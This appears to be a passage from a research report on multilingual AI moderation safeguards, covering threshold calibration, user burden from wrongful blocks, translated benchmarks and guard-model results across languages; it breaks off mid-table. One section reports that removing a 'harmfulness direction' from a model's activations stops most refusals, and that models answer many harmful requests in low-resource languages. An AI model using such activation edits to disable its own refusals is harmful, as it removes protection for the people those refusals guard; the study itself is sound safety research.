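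A single threshold for all the languages met the target on average but failed in Somali, where only 79.5% of the automatic labels were right. A separate Somali threshold raised that share to 94.4%. The share of Somali articles that went to people also rose, from 9.5% to 42.9%. The researchers recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples per language.

For safeguards, that is probably too optimistic. Every news article has a topic, but if 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains only about five harmful ones. Using a sample with a larger share of harmful messages makes the scores too high for real traffic. Suppose a safeguard calibrated on a test set that is half harmful gives a message a score of 0.87. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, the probability that this message is harmful is about 6%. Developers can correct for this only if they know what share of messages is harmful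 in each language.

The labelled messages used to set a threshold also have to resemble the ones the safeguard will screen. Vangala and Vangala repeated their test on tweets, setting thresholds on one official part of a dataset and checking them on another. The correct label was supposed to reach the threshold for 90% of tweets, but in Moroccan Arabic it did so for only 79.8%. When they combined the two parts and split them at random, the shortfall disappeared.

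### Translated tests

Developers who lack messages in a language often translate English ones. Du and colleagues found that this can hide much of a model's weakness in that language. They took questions from two test sets that people had translated, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translate the English originals again. The 25 models were more accurate on the AI translations in all 23 comparisons, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant. On a reading test, accuracy in Tamil was 15.3 points below English with the human translation and 6.2 points below with the AI translation.

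A likely reason is that AI translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for models than what people write. Some of the human translations may also have contained mistakes, since no native speaker checked either version for this comparison. The effect does not extend to all machine translation. The models lost 5.3 points relative to English on questions that the test sets' creators had machine-translated, more than the 4.1 points lost on human translations.

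Neither test set was about safety, but safety tests show signs of the same problem. Accuracy on safety questions fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, even though Tamil was the weaker language overall. People translated the toxic comments into Swahili, while GPT-6 Astra translated them into Tamil. A developer who relied on these results could easily conclude that Tamil needed less attention.

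Good alternatives are scarce. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses PolyGuardPrompts, a set of about 29,000 prompts and answers in 17 languages, to test whether its English performance carries over. But that set also consists of translated English safety data, as does the paper's own multilingual data. According to Zhang and colleagues, no existing safety test is unambiguous, comparable across languages and originally written in each of them.

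### A safeguard that can barely read the language

Recalibration can make a safeguard's scores accurately reflect its uncertainty, but it can't make the safeguard better at telling harmful content from harmless content. The main objection to the standard is therefore that a safeguard can meet it perfectly while protecting almost no one.

Suppose that in a third language, C, 1% of messages are harmful and AUC is 0.64, slightly better than the open toxicity classifier scored on the hard Portuguese test described earlier. The developer calibrates the scores, and the safeguard flags messages that are at least 6.2% likely to be harmful, as it does in A and B. Out of 100,000 messages in C, it flags about three and misses practically all of the 1,000 harmful ones. An audit of implied thresholds would find nothing wrong, because a borderline message in C is exactly as likely to be harmful as one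 in A.

If the safeguard could not read C at all, calibration would require it to give every message the same score, the prevalence of 1%. For an ordinary insult, where one miss is as bad as 15 wrongful flags, that score is below the threshold, and the safeguard would block nothing. For a harm so serious that one miss is as bad as 200 wrongful flags, the threshold is about 0.5%, and the safeguard would block every message in the language. Speakers of C would get either no protection or no service, depending on whether prevalence was below or above the threshold.

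Vangala and Vangala's results on tweets come close to this extreme. Their classifier sorted tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and had no training data in Oromo or Tigrinya. With the shared threshold, it labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets and 16.8% of Tigrinya tweets itself, and those labels were about as accurate as guessing. With separate thresholds, it passed 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya tweets to people. That is the right behaviour if people are available to review them, but a typical safeguard has no one to pass 95% of messages to, and lets through any it can't classify confidently.

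Defenders of the standard reply that this calls for a better model, and that no threshold can substitute for one. The example supports them, since raising recall in B to 90% was worse than having no safeguard, and doing the same in C would be worse still. Bakalar and colleagues regard measured unfairness as a symptom that should be traced to causes such as missing training data. In Long's terms, a common threshold on calibrated scores imposes risks proportionally, but speakers of C can still complain that a better model would impose less risk.

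In practice, though, an operator that measures only implied thresholds will never hear that complaint. Equal recall and equal false-positive rates are crude measures, but at least one of them will usually look bad when a safeguard works poorly in a language. The implied threshold can still look perfect, and a developer could exploit this by leaving a language's scores vague. Bakalar and colleagues describe a similar problem among human reviewers. A reviewer who cares less about one group may not be stricter or more lenient with it, but may rush and make more mistakes of both kinds. A company that spends little on Oromo is in much the same position. Bakalar and colleagues leave measuring this reviewer bias to future work.

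A better model may also be out of reach for now. Du and colleagues ran 81 training experiments to try to close the gaps. Models built on Qwen3.8 started out far weaker in Tamil than in English, and adding Tamil training data helped, but no mixture of data brought the loss below about 12 points. Models built on Google's Gemma 4 lost only about 4 points in Tamil before any training, and more training did not improve on that. Changing the base model can therefore reduce the loss more than further training does. One developer had published a model on each base, and the Qwen version lost 15.0 points in Tamil while the Gemma version lost 3.0. But even the Gemma models lost about 6 points in Swahili, and nothing the researchers tried reduced that by more than chance variation.

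Until a good enough model exists, someone has to decide what happens to messages in C. The operator could pay for human review or hold the product back, as in B, or restrict the riskiest features in that language. The cost-ratio rule can help compare these options if the operator counts the burden each would place on speakers of C. A common threshold alone does not settle the choice, and unless the operator does more, it leaves speakers of C with a safeguard that does almost nothing.

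## The case for equal user burden

A wrongful block can burden some users more than others. An English speaker whose harmless message is blocked may get it released within minutes. A Tamil speaker on the same service may have to decipher an English notice, write an appeal in a second language and wait for someone who can read the message. Even if the safeguard makes this mistake equally often in both languages, the Tamil speaker bears a greater burden. Supporters of equal user burden therefore want to equalize the total burden that wrongful interventions place on people.

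### Putting a number on burden

Over a month, the burden on an average user is

burden = N × F × k,

where N is the number of harmless messages the user sends, F is the false-positive rate and k is the average cost of each wrongful intervention. That cost can include rewriting the message, waiting, passing an identity check, appealing or losing an account. The operator has to express all of these in one unit, and the user's time is the simplest. A lost account is the hardest to convert. Chala (2026), in *Platform Oversight in Practice*, notes that in much of the Global South people often describe Meta's platforms as synonymous with the internet, so losing an account there may mean losing news, customers and contact with relatives.

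Multiplying a user's number of harmless messages (N) by the false-positive rate (F) gives the number of wrongful interventions that user faces. This measure avoids the birthday-greetings objection to false-positive rates. If people double their harmless messages by adding birthday greetings that the safeguard never flags, F halves but N doubles, so the burden stays the same.

Suppose each speaker of languages A and B from the earlier example sends 200 messages a month, of which 198 on average are harmless. The false-positive rate is 1% in both languages, so each speaker has about two harmless messages blocked a month. Clearing a wrongful block takes 10 minutes in A and 20 in B, so the monthly burden per speaker is about 20 minutes in A and 40 in B.

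To equalize the burdens by moving only B's threshold, the operator has to cut B's false-positive rate to 0.5%. Speakers of B then spend half as long on appeals, but recall in B drops from 37% to 28%, so the safeguard misses 718 of every 1,000 harmful messages in B instead of 628.

The cost-ratio rule also takes slow appeals into account, but it weighs them against missed harm. If one miss is as bad as 15 wrongful blocks in A, and a wrongful block is twice as bad in B as in A, then one miss in B is as bad as 7.5 wrongful blocks there. The best threshold for B then gives a false-positive rate of 1.1% and recall of 39%. Speakers of B would still spend more than twice as long on appeals as speakers of A.

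### Making mistakes cheaper

The operator can also leave the threshold alone and reduce k. If appeals in B took 10 minutes, the burdens would be equal at the original false-positive rate. When mistakes take users less time to resolve, the operator can also accept more of them to improve protection. The table shows how often the safeguard could wrongly intervene in B while keeping the burden at 20 minutes a month.

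| Time to clear one mistake in B | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.5% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 37% |
| 4 minutes | 2.5% | 52% |
| 1 minute | 10% | 76% |

Reviewers who speak B are probably the most useful investment, because people can then appeal in their own language and nobody has to translate the disputed message. The operator could also move appeals in B up the queue, or restore low-risk messages while reviewers consider them. The European Union's Digital Services Act provides for certified bodies that settle moderation disputes out of court. Chu (2026) compares these bodies with Meta's own appeals board in *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*. An outside body only lowers the burden if it can handle the user's language and if appealing to it is less trouble than putting up with the mistake.

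A one-minute mistake might be a warning that prompts people to reconsider but lets them send the message anyway, which means abusers can send theirs too. In the last row, 76% of harmful messages would trigger a warning, but about 37% of those senders would have to give up for the warnings to prevent as much harm as blocking 28% of harmful messages outright. Everyone might also learn to ignore the warnings if they appeared on a tenth of all harmless messages.

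### Counting missed harm

So far the calculation covers only wrongful interventions, and an operator could reduce that burden to zero by switching the safeguard off. A fuller count adds the harm that gets through:

full burden = N × F × k + M × (1 − R) × h,

where M is the number of harmful messages per user, R is recall and h is the cost of each miss, in the same unit as k. That cost includes the work of reporting the message and trying to get it removed. A special issue of the Journal of Online Trust and Safety (2026) summarises research by Gamage and colleagues, who found that deepfakes in South Asian languages stayed on platforms after people reported them, while English equivalents came down.

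Counting missed harmful messages as well as time spent on appeals can reverse the conclusion about B's stricter threshold. Halving the false-positive rate saves B's 500 speakers 165 hours of appeals a month but lets through 90 more harmful messages. The speakers benefit overall only if the average missed message does less harm than 110 minutes of appeals. A mild insult may do less harm than that, but a death threat almost certainly does more.

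It also shows how little the threshold can do for B. If a miss is as bad as 150 minutes of appeals, the full burden is about 50 minutes a month in A. In B it is at least 228 minutes at any threshold, and still about 195 if appeals become as quick as in A. Most of B's burden comes from harm that the safeguard fails to recognise. (These are averages, and a few people may receive most of the abuse.)

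### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first developed measures of burden for decisions such as loans. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) searches for the smallest change that would reverse a model's decision, which for a rejected applicant might be $5,000 more income and 30 more points on a credit score. It defines a group's burden as the average size of that change. For a safeguard, the size of the change would be how much of a harmless message the writer has to reword. This is a poor measure of effort, though, because replacing one word is easy for a fluent writer and hard for someone who doesn't know which word triggered the safeguard.

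*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when people adapt to a rule. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but applicants can make themselves look 20 points safer and will do so to get a loan. The lender then has to require an apparent chance of 70%, so applicants whose real chance is between 50% and 70% have to make themselves look safer to get a loan they already deserved. The paper calls the average cost to deserving applicants the social burden. It proves that this burden rises whenever a lender becomes more accurate by allowing for such tactics. The burden can also fall hardest on disadvantaged groups.

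Something similar could happen when abusers misspell insults to evade a safeguard. If the operator responds by lowering the threshold, people whose dialect has unusual spellings may have to write more carefully than before. The proof assumes that people respond perfectly to a rule they know, which Milli and colleagues admit is unlikely.

In public administration, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for the work of learning the state's rules, complying with them and coping with the stress of dealing with it. A wrongful block can impose all three, so the time a user spends on an appeal form is only part of the burden.

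*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the formula. It multiplies the share of qualified people whom a model rejects by the average effort needed to reverse the rejection. (*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes another measure that combines burden with this error rate.) Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues point out that equal error rates do not guarantee equal burdens, because the same remedy can be much harder for some people. For example, retaking an exam is easier for students who can afford tutoring. An appeal form available only in English creates the same kind of inequality.

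### Two studies of unequal burdens

A health study illustrates what false-positive rates leave out. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) tested CognoMemory, a British tool that looks for signs of dementia or mild cognitive impairment in people's spoken answers to 14 questions. Everyone took the test in English, and the tool wrongly flagged 33.2% of 202 healthy multilingual speakers and 13.2% of 219 healthy people who spoke only English.

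Speech recognition does not seem to explain the gap, because transcripts were about equally accurate for both groups. The gap appeared in models that used people's words, while models that used only the sound of their speech showed no significant difference overall.

The severity of the mistakes varied too. The tool wrongly flagged 37% of Somali speakers and 35% of South Asian speakers from Sheffield. But it wrongly identified dementia in 25% of the Sheffield group, compared with 12% of the Somali group; the other false flags were for mild impairment. If a false sign of dementia is even 1.2 times as bad as a false sign of mild impairment, the Sheffield group bore the greater burden. With only about 50 people in each group, this ranking could be due to chance, but the calculation shows why the type of error matters.

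Pahar and colleagues did not measure the harm the false flags caused people, though they mention anxiety and unnecessary diagnostic procedures. They also had no multilingual participants with cognitive impairment, so they could not measure whether the tool's recall was also higher for multilingual speakers.

The best recent evidence on online moderation concerns appeals. Meta's Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews a small selection of the company's moderation decisions. After the Board takes up a case, Meta sometimes concedes a mistake and reverses its decision, and the Board then issues a short summary decision. Otherwise, a panel reviews the case in full. Chala examined 147 Board decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found that 49% of English cases ended in a summary decision, compared with 28% of non-English cases.

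Language made no significant difference to the result of a full review. The Board overturned Meta's decision in 64% of English cases and 73% of non-English ones, but the comparison covered only 72 cases. If a full review takes longer, people who post in languages other than English may wait longer for an equally good result. However, Chala did not measure waiting times, and a full review also has advantages, including a reasoned judgment.

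The language data are a bigger problem. The language was unclear in 75 of the 147 cases, and Chala counted all of them as English, so only 18 of the 93 "English" cases were definitely in English. Chala argues that this coding, if anything, understates the differences, since many of the unclear cases probably involved other languages. But it could also overstate them. If summary decisions mention the language less often because they are shorter, counting unclear cases as English would make English cases look more likely to end in summary decisions.

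### Should burdens be equal?

If A is English, an operator could equalize the burdens in A and B by making English speakers wait longer, which philosophers call levelling down. If clearing a mistake in A took 20 minutes instead of 10, both groups would have a burden of about 40 minutes, and nobody in B would be better off.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common methods for making models fairer routinely equalize groups by harming one without helping the other. They imagine a cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its designers can catch more of the missed cases by flagging Black patients at a lower estimated risk, until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains at that point, they can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which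 helps no one.

Software that equalizes outcomes while keeping accuracy as high as possible will often help one group and harm the other, because changing borderline decisions in both groups is usually the way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Reports usually give only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell that one group has lost out. Stricter parity rules can even leave both groups worse off, a possibility that Bakalar and colleagues cite from welfare economics.

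Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some circumstances. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered the state's marriage law, to support same-sex couples. A developer could likewise withhold a model that works well only for some groups, to put pressure on everyone to improve it. But levelling down safeguards in protest would harm people who need protection from threats.

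Taking something from the better-served group is easier to defend when the other group gains. Reviewers are scarce, but an operator can move some of them from A to B. If clearing a mistake then took 12 minutes in both languages, speakers of A would lose about four minutes a month and speakers of B would gain 16. The usual objection to levelling down doesn't apply to this kind of redistribution. An operator can't transfer a model's accuracy from English to Tamil in a similar way.

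Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum standard for every group, which they call levelling up. For user burden, this could be a limit of, say, 30 minutes a month in any language. In their cancer screening example, they accept more false alarms among disadvantaged patients and add resources to follow them up. This doesn't transfer easily to moderation, where more false alarms would block more harmless speech from the people the policy is meant to help, so the follow-up would have to be very quick.

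### Priority for the worst-served

Another option, proposed by Barrainkua and colleagues, is to reduce the highest group burden even if the gap between groups grows. Their method retrains a model to give more weight to qualified people who would find a rejection hard to reverse. In one test on American income data, with people grouped by race, this reduced the highest burden from 4.56 to 3.01 but widened the gap between groups from 0.03 to 0.85. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred the original model, although the worst-off group did much better under the new one.

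By contrast, a standard method for equalizing men's and women's chances of a correct positive decision reduced both chances to about zero in the same study. Under one measure of the burden of reversing a decision, the highest burden doubled, from 6.4 to 13.0. These burdens are distances between people's data, not hours or money, so they show how the methods differ but not how much anyone would suffer.

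The retraining method does not require data on which group each person belongs to. That could be useful for safeguards, since language identifiers often fail on transliterated text and dialects. Someone would still have to identify the language varieties to check who had benefited.

Under strict priority, the needs of one very poorly served language can determine policy for all the others. Suppose languages A, B and C have equal numbers of speakers, who face monthly burdens of 20, 40 and 120 minutes each, respectively. The operator has the budget either to cut C's burden to 118 minutes or to cut B's to 10. Strict priority requires the project for C, even though it saves two minutes per person instead of 30. It would also forbid a new appeals process that saved speakers of A and B ten minutes a month each but added one minute for speakers of C.

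A milder version gives larger burdens more weight without always giving the largest one priority. One simple method is to add up the squares of the burdens. The project for B then reduces the total by 1,500 (from 40² to 10²), while the project for C reduces it by only 476. If the project for C could cut C's burden to 110 minutes, it would reduce the total by 2,300, and the operator should choose C. Other weights are possible, and the operator would have to defend the ones it chose. It would also have to decide whether a language with few speakers should count for less.

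Measurement errors make strict priority even riskier. If an operator surveys a few dozen people in each of 40 languages, the language with the highest measured burden may well be a small one whose result was high by chance.

### People who give up

Burden is much harder to measure than a false-positive rate. Operators can record how long appeals take, but this leaves out the many people who never appeal, and abolishing appeals would reduce the recorded time to zero. Suppose 60 of every 100 people wrongly blocked in language A appeal, and each spends 10 minutes on it. In language B, only 20 of every 100 appeal, and each spends 20 minutes. Averaged over all wrongful blocks, the recorded time is six minutes in A and four in B, so B appears to have the lighter burden even though its appeals take twice as long.

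The Oversight Board's records may reflect the same problem. According to Chala, appeals come mostly from North America and Europe, and relatively few come from sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Possible reasons include poor awareness of the process, unreliable infrastructure and language barriers. Differences in the number of users or moderation mistakes could also contribute, so the figures can't show how many people gave up. The cognitive-screening study lost people earlier. The multilingual people with cognitive impairment the researchers encountered did not know enough English to complete the test, so its error rates exclude them.

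Milli and colleagues' definition can be used to include people who give up. It counts the burden each deserving person would bear to get the right decision, whether or not that person would think it worth the effort. An operator could estimate this by paying speakers of each language to send harmless messages that the safeguard is known to block, pursue every appeal to the end, and record how long the process takes and how often it fails. This would probably still understate the burden, because paid testers would be more persistent and better informed than most users and would have no real account, income or reputation at stake.

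## Whether the gap comes from the threshold or from the model

If a safeguard serves Arabic speakers worse than English speakers, the operator needs to know whether the Arabic scores are consistently too high or too low, or whether they fail to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. An operator with a few hundred labelled messages can correct a consistent shift in a day by changing the threshold. If the scores separate messages poorly, the developer has to train the model to read Arabic better, which takes far longer and may not work.

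A model's confidence scores are often too high or too low in some languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested a model that acts on its own answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. The threshold needed to keep errors within 5% was 0.52 in English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

AUC limits how much a new threshold can achieve. Pick any threshold, with recall R and false-positive rate F, and join that point on the ROC curve to the curve's two ends with straight lines. The area under those lines is (1 + R − F)/2. An ordinary ROC curve bulges above the lines, so AUC is at least that large, and therefore

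R − F ≤ 2 × AUC − 1.

With an AUC of 0.9, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by up to 80 percentage points. With an AUC of 0.6, the limit is 20 points, so a safeguard that catches 90% of harmful messages must also flag at least 70% of harmless ones.

### Five systems in eleven languages

The October 2026 study by Sabadin and colleagues gives the most direct evidence. They used HateCheck, an English test suite, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends it to ten more languages with cases that native-speaking experts wrote or validated. Each language had 882 to 973 harmless contrast cases, such as counter-speech, negated hateful statements, and swearing for emphasis, and 138 to 145 harmful cases, all examples of implicit hate.

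They ran five systems on these cases:

- **A word list** that flags any text containing a word from HurtLex, a multilingual lexicon of offensive words.
- **A toxicity classifier** that flags scores of 0.5 or more.
- **Qwen3Guard** in a small version (0.6 billion parameters) and a larger one (8 billion), which flag a text by labelling it "Unsafe".
- **PolyGuard**, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, which flags a text when it puts the probability of harm at 0.5 or more.

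The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Sabadin founded and runs the moderation company Tuteliq AB, Harding co-founded it, and Kingston advises it. The company develops systems that look for harmful behaviour across a conversation, and the researchers argue that such systems should work better across languages than ones that react to words. They didn't test that claim, but they did test their claim that existing systems react mostly to words, and they have released the outputs for every case so that others can check the figures.

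In the table, the first number is the percentage of harmless contrast cases flagged and the second is the percentage of implicit hate missed.

| | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 41 / 15 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| Mandarin | 42 / 54 | 62 / 19 | 40 / 28 | 23 / 24 | 61 / 6 |
| Spanish | 37 / 63 | 56 / 29 | 49 / 19 | 31 / 9 | 64 / 4 |
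| Italian | 33 / 75 | 47 / 39 | 49 / 24 | 26 / 11 | 59 / 1 |
| Dutch | 31 / 67 | 39 / 37 | 46 / 26 | 25 / 10 | 59 / 2 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 52 / 40 | 50 / 33 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Portuguese | 29 / 75 | 58 / 25 | 44 / 28 | 26 / 12 | 64 / 4 |
| French | 21 / 74 | 42 / 54 | 42 / 25 | 30 / 12 | 63 / 5 |
| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 44 / 42 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 43 / 50 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
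| Hindi in Latin script | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 23 / 72 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

No system kept both error rates below 20% in any language. The second table shows separability, measured by AUC for systems that give scores. The word list gives no scores, so the table uses its balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed. The first column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who labelled the same cases. Balanced accuracy equals AUC for yes-or-no judgments, so the columns are comparable.

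| | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mandarin | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Italian | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| German | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
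| Portuguese | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Of the 55 pairs of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers, by 6 to 55 points. Three of the four exceptions are the guard models in French, where the native speakers also did badly. The fourth is PolyGuard in Dutch, which is barely an exception. The native-speaker benchmark is unusually high in English because the English suite kept only cases that most annotators agreed on, but 46 of the 50 pairs in other languages also fell reliably short.

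### Where a new threshold would help

The classifier looks at first like a clear case of a misplaced threshold. Its typical score on harmless cases is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 makes it miss more hate in French and wrongly flag more harmless cases in Portuguese. Across the eleven languages, it tended to miss less hate where it flagged more harmless cases (a rank correlation of −0.73), as one would expect if the level of the scores determines which error is more common in each language. The word list shows the same pattern even more strongly (−0.91), because its errors depend on how many of a language's words it contains.

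Separate thresholds would mostly trade one kind of error for the other. With an AUC of 0.53, the classifier's recall in French can exceed its false-positive rate by at most about 6 percentage points. To catch the same share of hate in French as it does in Portuguese, it would have to flag at least 69% of harmless contrast cases, up from 42%.

Adjusting the threshold could help the guard models more. In English, the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard rank the cases about equally well, yet PolyGuard flags more than twice as many harmless cases and misses almost no hate. Most of that difference comes from the models' thresholds, and an operator who finds PolyGuard too strict could raise its threshold. Qwen3Guard offers a cruder adjustment, which is to count its "Controversial" label as a flag too. For the small version, this raises the share of harmless cases flagged to between 78% and 85% in ten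 of the languages.

### Arabic and Hindi in Latin script

By contrast, the gap between Qwen3Guard 8B's results in English and Arabic comes from the model. It flags 26% of harmless contrast cases in English and 29% in Arabic, so it is about equally strict in both. But it misses 9% of implicit hate in English and 63% in Arabic. To match its English recall, it would have to flag at least 73% of harmless cases in Arabic and at least 83% in romanised Hindi. The texts are readable enough, since native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi.

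Larger guard models haven't closed the gap between languages. In Arabic, AUC rose from 0.55 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.59 for both the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The average over the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The difference between the best and worst language therefore grew from 0.20 to 0.29 for the larger Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for PolyGuard, even though PolyGuard's training data covered both Arabic and Hindi.

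All three guard models flagged fewer harmless cases in romanised Hindi than in any other language, and the word list flagged none. But these four systems also missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language, or tied for the most, so a report that gave only false-positive rates would make it look like the best-treated language. A high miss rate isn't inevitable, since the toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hate in romanised Hindi, though partly because it also flagged 58% of the harmless cases.

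The suite has no Hindi in Devanagari, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from the script. Other studies suggest that script matters, but not always in the same direction. *Script Gap* (2025) gave models the same health messages in Indian languages' own scripts and in Latin script, and their F1 scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin script. *BanglaShield* (2026) found that romanised Bangla lowered detection of unsafe prompts in every system except Llama Guard 3, which wrongly flagged 19.8% of safe prompts. But in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), models gave steadier results on Urdu in Latin script than in its usual Nastaliq script, though that finding rests on one dataset for each script.

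The five-system study can fairly be criticized for using the guard models for something they weren't built to do. They screen requests to a chatbot, and a hateful remark isn't a request. *HaloGuard 1.0* lets bare insults through by design for this reason. This mismatch could explain why a guard misses implicit hate in general, but not why the same guard catches 91% of it in English and 37% in Arabic. The cases in different languages aren't translations of one another, so some of that difference may come from how the experts wrote them.

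### Recognising harm without acting on it

In June 2026, Aziz, Hanif and Koto offered a more hopeful diagnosis in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They studied the chat models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models rarely refused harmless requests in either group.

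A model that answers a harmful request in Khmer may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have registered the harm internally without refusing. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues looked at activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts in the high-resource languages, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction", v. A new prompt x with activations h(x) then gets a harmfulness score:

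s(x) = h(x) · v.

Removing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests in the high-resource languages, so the direction helps cause refusals. It also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, with an AUC mostly above 0.85. But harmful prompts in those languages had lower scores, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models refuse, as if the models had a threshold that suited English but was too high for Khmer.

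With one or two labelled harmful examples and one or two labelled harmless ones in a language, the researchers could often set a much better threshold on these scores. Their full method used 32 examples of each kind. It added the harmfulness direction to the activations when a classifier judged a prompt harmful, and removed it otherwise. In the six low-resource languages, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

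That closes a little over half of the gap with the high-resource languages. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly judged harmless. In Qwen, 68% were prompts that the classifier had judged harmful and that the model answered anyway, so even a perfect threshold wouldn't have stopped them. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which an operator using a closed model doesn't have.

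*Minionese* (July 2026) similarly found that harm remained detectable inside the models it studied in all but the lowest-resource languages, where some failures began at the detection stage.

### How both findings can be true

The two studies tested tasks of very different difficulty. Aziz and colleagues tested whether a model's activations separate harmful requests from ordinary, unrelated ones. A model could do that in Swahili by recognising a few words connected with weapons or drugs. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether a model's output separates hate from harmless text that resembles it, which requires the model to work out how the writer is using the words. A model can plausibly succeed at the first task in a language and fail at the second.

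*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (September 2026) tested this by repeating the June study's method but replacing its harmless prompts with ones from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. In Qwen2.5-7B, the harder prompts lowered AUC by 0.003 in English, 0.017 in other high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed a similar progression.

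A fall of 0.276 would lower a good AUC of 0.90 to 0.62. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent recognition of harm in low-resource languages was recognition of topic or vocabulary, and no threshold can turn that into a judgment about intent. Some of the fall may come from translation, because XSTest's questions originated in English, and a harmless play on the word "kill" can become nonsense or a real threat in Yoruba.

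However, the reply doesn't fully explain the results in Arabic and Hindi. The June study counts both as medium-resource languages, a group in which the harder prompts lowered performance by only 0.042. So the guard models' near-chance scores on Arabic hate speech could still come from the models failing to use information they contain.

Researchers could settle this for a given model, such as PolyGuard, by measuring its AUC on the Arabic contrast cases and implicit hate twice, once from its activations and once from its output. Its output gives 0.59. If its activations gave something near the native speakers' 0.86, a small labelled sample might be enough to repair it. If they also gave about 0.59, the model would need better training in Arabic. The cases would have to be written by native speakers, because translated tests can overstate how well a model handles a weak language.

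### What an F1 score conceals

Developers of guard models often publish only an F1 score for each language, which can't distinguish a threshold problem from a model problem. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Two models can have similar F1 scores but very different error rates. On the simplest queries in BABELSAFE, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues built from AI regulations in 13 language settings, two versions of Llama Guard 3 had F1 scores of 0.48 and 0.50. The smaller one caught 46% of harmful queries and flagged 46% of harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing. The larger one caught 34% and flagged only 3%. If 1% of messages were harmful, as in the earlier examples, the same rates would give F1 scores of 0.02 and 0.16. The scores were similar in the test only because so many of its queries were harmful.

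Two better models both scored 0.85. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of harmful queries and flagged 27% of harmless ones, while the smaller version of the researchers' own BabelGuard caught 83% and flagged 13%. The choice between them depends on whether missed harm or wrongful flags matter more.

These error rates are averages over all the languages. Zhao and colleagues report results by language only for the larger BabelGuard, and only as F1 scores. Across languages, it scored 0.95 to 0.99 on the simplest queries, 0.88 to 0.93 on queries that hide or mention harm in more complex ways, and 0.62 to 0.68 on AI answers. These narrow ranges suggest that training data in each language can bring a model to a similar level in all of them. But the model had trained on the benchmark's own rules and templates, and the benchmark includes no low-resource languages. The F1 scores also don't show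 whether the model makes the same kind of error in Arabic as in Korean.

The report on *HaloGuard 1.0* gives both error rates, to its developer's credit. These are for the smaller of its two models:

| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
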